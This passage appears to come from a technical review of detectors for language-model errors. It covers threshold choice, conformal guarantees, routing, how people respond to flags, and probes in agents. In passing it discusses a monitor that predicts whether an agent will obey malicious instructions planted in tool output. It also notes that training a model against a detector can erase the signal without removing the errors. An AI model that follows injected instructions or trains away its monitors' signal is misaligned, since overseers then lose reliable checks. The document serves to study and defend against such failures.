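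A detector with a high AUROC can still fail at a strict threshold. Suppose 6% of safe cases score higher than every unsafe case, and the other 94% score lower than every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags only 5% of safe cases catches no unsafe ones. Gao found nearly this with a monitor that predicts whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe cases caught none of the 38 unsafe ones. Gao treats this as insufficient evidence because the plan, fixed in advance, required 40 unsafe cases. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to flag 10% of safe cases flagged 19% and 20% on the test data.

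The threshold should also reflect what mistakes cost. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is wrong, and a review would catch the error, a review is worth its cost when:

$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

If a review costs $10 and an error costs $500, every answer with more than a 2% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing. This rule only works if the detector is calibrated, so that about 2% of the answers it gives a 2% chance of error are wrong. Operators can test this by grouping graded answers from their own deployment by score and comparing each group's average score with its error rate. Rathmayr and colleagues found a calibration error of up to 0.12 on individual tasks, which is far too large for a 2% threshold.

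### Guarantees for accepted answers

An error rate measured on a sample can be too low by chance. Conformal methods and related forms of risk control allow for this by adding a safety margin when they set the threshold. Several groups, including Mohri and Hashimoto, applied them to language models in 2024. The methods work with any score, but a poor score makes the system withhold more answers.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examines when such a guarantee is possible at all. In the simplest version, if $\hat{R}$ is the error rate among $n$ accepted answers in the labelled sample, a threshold passes only if:

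$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With 700 accepted answers, an observed error rate of 5% and $\delta$ at 0.1, the left side is 9.6%. The sample therefore supports a 10% limit but not a 5% one. A 5% limit would require at most two wrong answers among the 700.

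Tighter formulas reduce the margin. Kotte tested three on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and strict target, using scores based on the models' outputs rather than their activations. The simplest formula certified 51 combinations and the best one 80. The main obstacle was that the models made too many errors. If a share $\mu$ of all answers is wrong, the share that a system has to withhold to reach the target is at least:

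$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

In the worked example, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% requires withholding at least 4.04% of the 10,000 answers. A perfect detector would do this by withholding 404 wrong answers, leaving 96 errors among 9,596. The example's detector withholds 1,350 answers and leaves an error rate of 1.2%. On NQ-Open, Kotte's models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so reducing the error rate to 10% would require withholding at least 78% of the answers, even with a perfect detector.

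Methods differ in what they promise. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) compares several. Conformal risk control limits the average value of a loss. COIN limits the error rate among accepted answers with high probability. LEC uses a condition on averages:

$$E[Z] - \alpha E[S] \le 0$$

$S$ is 1 if the system accepts an answer and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is 1 only if the system accepts a wrong answer. In the worked example, the system accepts 86.5% of all answers, and 1% of all answers are both accepted and wrong. For a target of 2%, the left side is 1% − 2% × 86.5%, or −0.73%, so the condition holds. LEC can also extend to systems that pass questions between models.

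One can instead limit false alarms, which requires enough independent safe cases. If the threshold is the highest score among $n$ such cases, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. For 95% confidence, a limit of 5% therefore takes at least 59 cases, and a limit of 10% takes 29. Gao had only 23 in one experiment, so no threshold could guarantee either limit with that confidence, even though the monitor's AUROC was 0.87.

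All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Kotte tested 16 transfers, each applying a threshold set on one dataset to another dataset whose error rate was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target. An adaptive method, which adjusts the threshold after each graded answer, also failed on 14. But its rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after an error, which makes the system accept more answers, so this failure is weak evidence against adaptive methods.

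Even when the assumption holds, the error rate for some groups of cases can exceed the limit set on the average. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) introduces a method meant to keep the error rate within its limit at every point in a stream of questions. In an experiment with five levels of question, the method released 88% of the answers at the first level, and 89% of these passed an automatic check. At the fifth level it released 6%, and 51% of these passed. A user who asked only fifth-level questions would see a much higher error rate than the overall figure suggests.

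### Passing questions to a stronger model

Asking a second model helps only if it does better on the flagged questions. In the worked example, 30% of the 1,350 flagged answers are wrong. If a stronger model gets 10% of these questions wrong, it makes 135 errors. Adding the 100 errors that the detector missed gives an overall error rate of 2.4% instead of 5%. If the stronger model gets 30% wrong, routing questions to it doesn't lower the error rate. Its average accuracy on a benchmark may be a poor guide, because the flagged questions are probably harder than most.

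*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a router of this kind, unrelated to the method called DRIFT in PARALLAX. A small neural network reads the question's hidden states at a middle layer and estimates whether the model will answer correctly. The router can therefore redirect a question before the model writes anything, and the network needs less than 0.1% of the computation for one token. Across three models and four question sets, AUROC at the best layer for each test was 0.71 to 0.87 from the question alone and 0.76 to 0.94 with the answer included.

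Bhatnagar and colleagues report no test in which a second model answered the redirected questions. They report that withholding the least confident fifth of answers raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on trivia questions from 85.7% to 91.6%, and that withholding three fifths raised it to 97.7%. But their list of datasets gives this model an accuracy of 56.7% on the same questions. If that figure is right, even a perfect detector could raise accuracy only to 71% by withholding a fifth of the answers. They also say that the method can't detect mistakes in reasoning or errors that come from wrong training data.

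In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from the question whether each of several models would succeed, then used the predictions to route each question to a model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. The quality of the predictions limited the results more than the routing rule did.

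Those predictions became less accurate when a model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy on maths problems from 87% to 92% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76. The probe runs on the question before the reasoning starts, so its prediction can't reflect mistakes that the model makes or corrects along the way.

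### How people respond to flags

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer notices and corrects them. In the Kenyan clinics, the language model gave harmful advice in 115 of the 1,469 encounters, and 67 harmful recommendations reached the final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. But in 118 encounters, the system led clinicians to remove all the risk from their original notes. Only 50 encounters contained a hallucination, so a perfect hallucination detector would have missed at least 65 of the 115 with harmful advice.

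Marking doubtful passages can help. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions using a language model's responses about fictional company documents. Some of the responses contained planted errors, and participants could open the documents. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly.

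| Marking | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with explanations | 86.9% |

Participants ranked the version with explanations most useful, although it did not produce more correct answers. They opened the source documents about 9 times per 20 responses with explanations, compared with 12 with colours alone. The evidence for this difference is weak, but some participants wrote that the explanations saved them effort. Explanations might therefore lead people to trust a flag instead of checking it.

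The flags came from GPT-5, not from activations, and they were unusually good. They covered every sentence with a planted error, and 85% of the flagged sentences contained one. Participants would probably benefit less from a detector whose flags are right 30% of the time. In a further test, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half the responses. Participants got 79% of the questions right with reversed labels and 90% with the original ones, although the two sets used different material.

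Probes can also help select conversations for expert review. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes that detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, whether or not an answer is wrong. These probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. A hospital could use such a probe to find the conversations in which an error would matter most and send them for closer checks.

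### Detectors inside agents

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands, such as one to book a flight. If a user asks for a flight from Melbourne to Sydney without giving a date, the agent may invent one. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) counts any value invented this way as a hallucination, even if it is plausible.

The Latent Critic is a detector made of a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the unchanged model and modifies a separate copy of its hidden states. After the agent finishes a tool call, the critic outputs an approval, a wrong-tool label or the invented value. With Qwen3 4B, its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear probe. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of sound calls, the critic detected 39% of the hallucinations and the probe detected 4%.

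Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then let the critic block calls during 500 tasks with a simulated user. In one version the agent received only a general error message, and in the other the message named the invented value.

| | No blocking | General message | Message naming the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed values that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required values that the agent executed | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
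| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Sound calls blocked | none | 9.4% | 2.9% |

The agent recovered from 37% of blocks when the message named the flagged value, compared with 24% when the message was general. Both versions used the same detector, so the difference comes from the message. With the general message, the agent often guessed another value or changed the wrong one. Each check added less than 10 milliseconds. On unfamiliar tools, the critic still made the executed values more reliable, but it blocked 13% of sound calls, and the agent completed only about 2% of tasks with or without the critic.

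A label-free signal can also control how much an agent reasons. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, take one hidden state $h_t$ at each turn of a conversation and measure whether successive changes point the same way:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{v_t\cdot v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t-1}\rVert}, \qquad v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

A value of $\kappa_t$ near −1 means that the hidden state has reversed direction, which was more common in failed tasks. The agent writes out extra reasoning when $\kappa_t$ falls below a threshold. A second trigger uses how quickly the hidden states spread out from turn to turn. On simulated airline and shop enquiries, reported success rose from 24.1% to 39.6% while the number of tokens fell by 11.2%.

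Most of that gain comes from reasoning in the first two turns, not from the geometry. The 24.1% is for an agent that never uses extra reasoning, and the 39.6% takes the better of the two triggers in each setting. The triggered agents also used extra reasoning in the first two turns, and an agent that used it only then averaged 34.9%. Using $\kappa_t$ in all four settings gave 39.4%, so it added about 4.5 percentage points. The spread trigger is hard to explain, because it fires when spread grows quickly, which was more typical of successful tasks. Triggering the same amount of reasoning at random turns would show whether the timing matters.

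Detecting a fault does not always help to correct it. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and had open models continue from them. Probes detected the errors (AUROCs above 0.98) but could not predict which of them would make the final answer wrong (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53).

Researchers tried three responses to an alarm. Asking the model to recheck its work took the least computation and brought little overall benefit. Having it redo the previous step broke right answers nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. The third response generated several continuations and kept the one with the lowest probe score. It corrected more answers than it broke in all three models tested, though with Llama 3.1 8B it corrected only four and broke none. It also increased the computation needed to run the model about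 tenfold.

Redoing the previous step cut the share of problems that triggered the probe from nearly all to about a third, without a matching improvement in accuracy. A lower score after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the answer is now right. Even without planted errors, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, and the errors lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Most wrong answers must have had other causes, so removing the planted errors could not have corrected many of them.

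### Deployment, access and upkeep

Published evidence from medicine is thin even for hallucination checks in general. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* found 21 relevant sources, only five of which were empirical studies or evaluations of models. Developers have reported related uses. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says the Japanese firm Rakuten deployed its probes to find personal data in text. The probes read the hidden states of a second model and cost 10 to 500 times less than common setups in which a language model does the checking. This suggests probes can be practical to run, but finding personal data is a different task from finding false answers.

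A company that uses a closed model through an online service usually has to rely on an open observer model, which may miss information specific to the model that wrote the text. Rathmayr and colleagues note that each of their probes is tied to one observer, one layer and one numeric precision (how finely the computer rounds the model's numbers).

A detector that reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the output needs refitting when the developer updates that model. A separate observer model's hidden states don't change with the update, but the updated model may make different errors, so the threshold and any guarantee need checking again. Changes to the prompt, the users or the reasoning effort can also change the errors and make new checks necessary. Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, because the training may remove the signal it reads without removing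 the errors.

To find out how many errors get through, someone has to check a random sample of unflagged answers. If 299 such answers contain no errors, the true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. In the original worked example, a sample of this size would contain three or four errors on average. If these are mostly of one kind, such as outdated facts, a stricter threshold may not help much, and checking all answers of that kind against a current source would be more useful.
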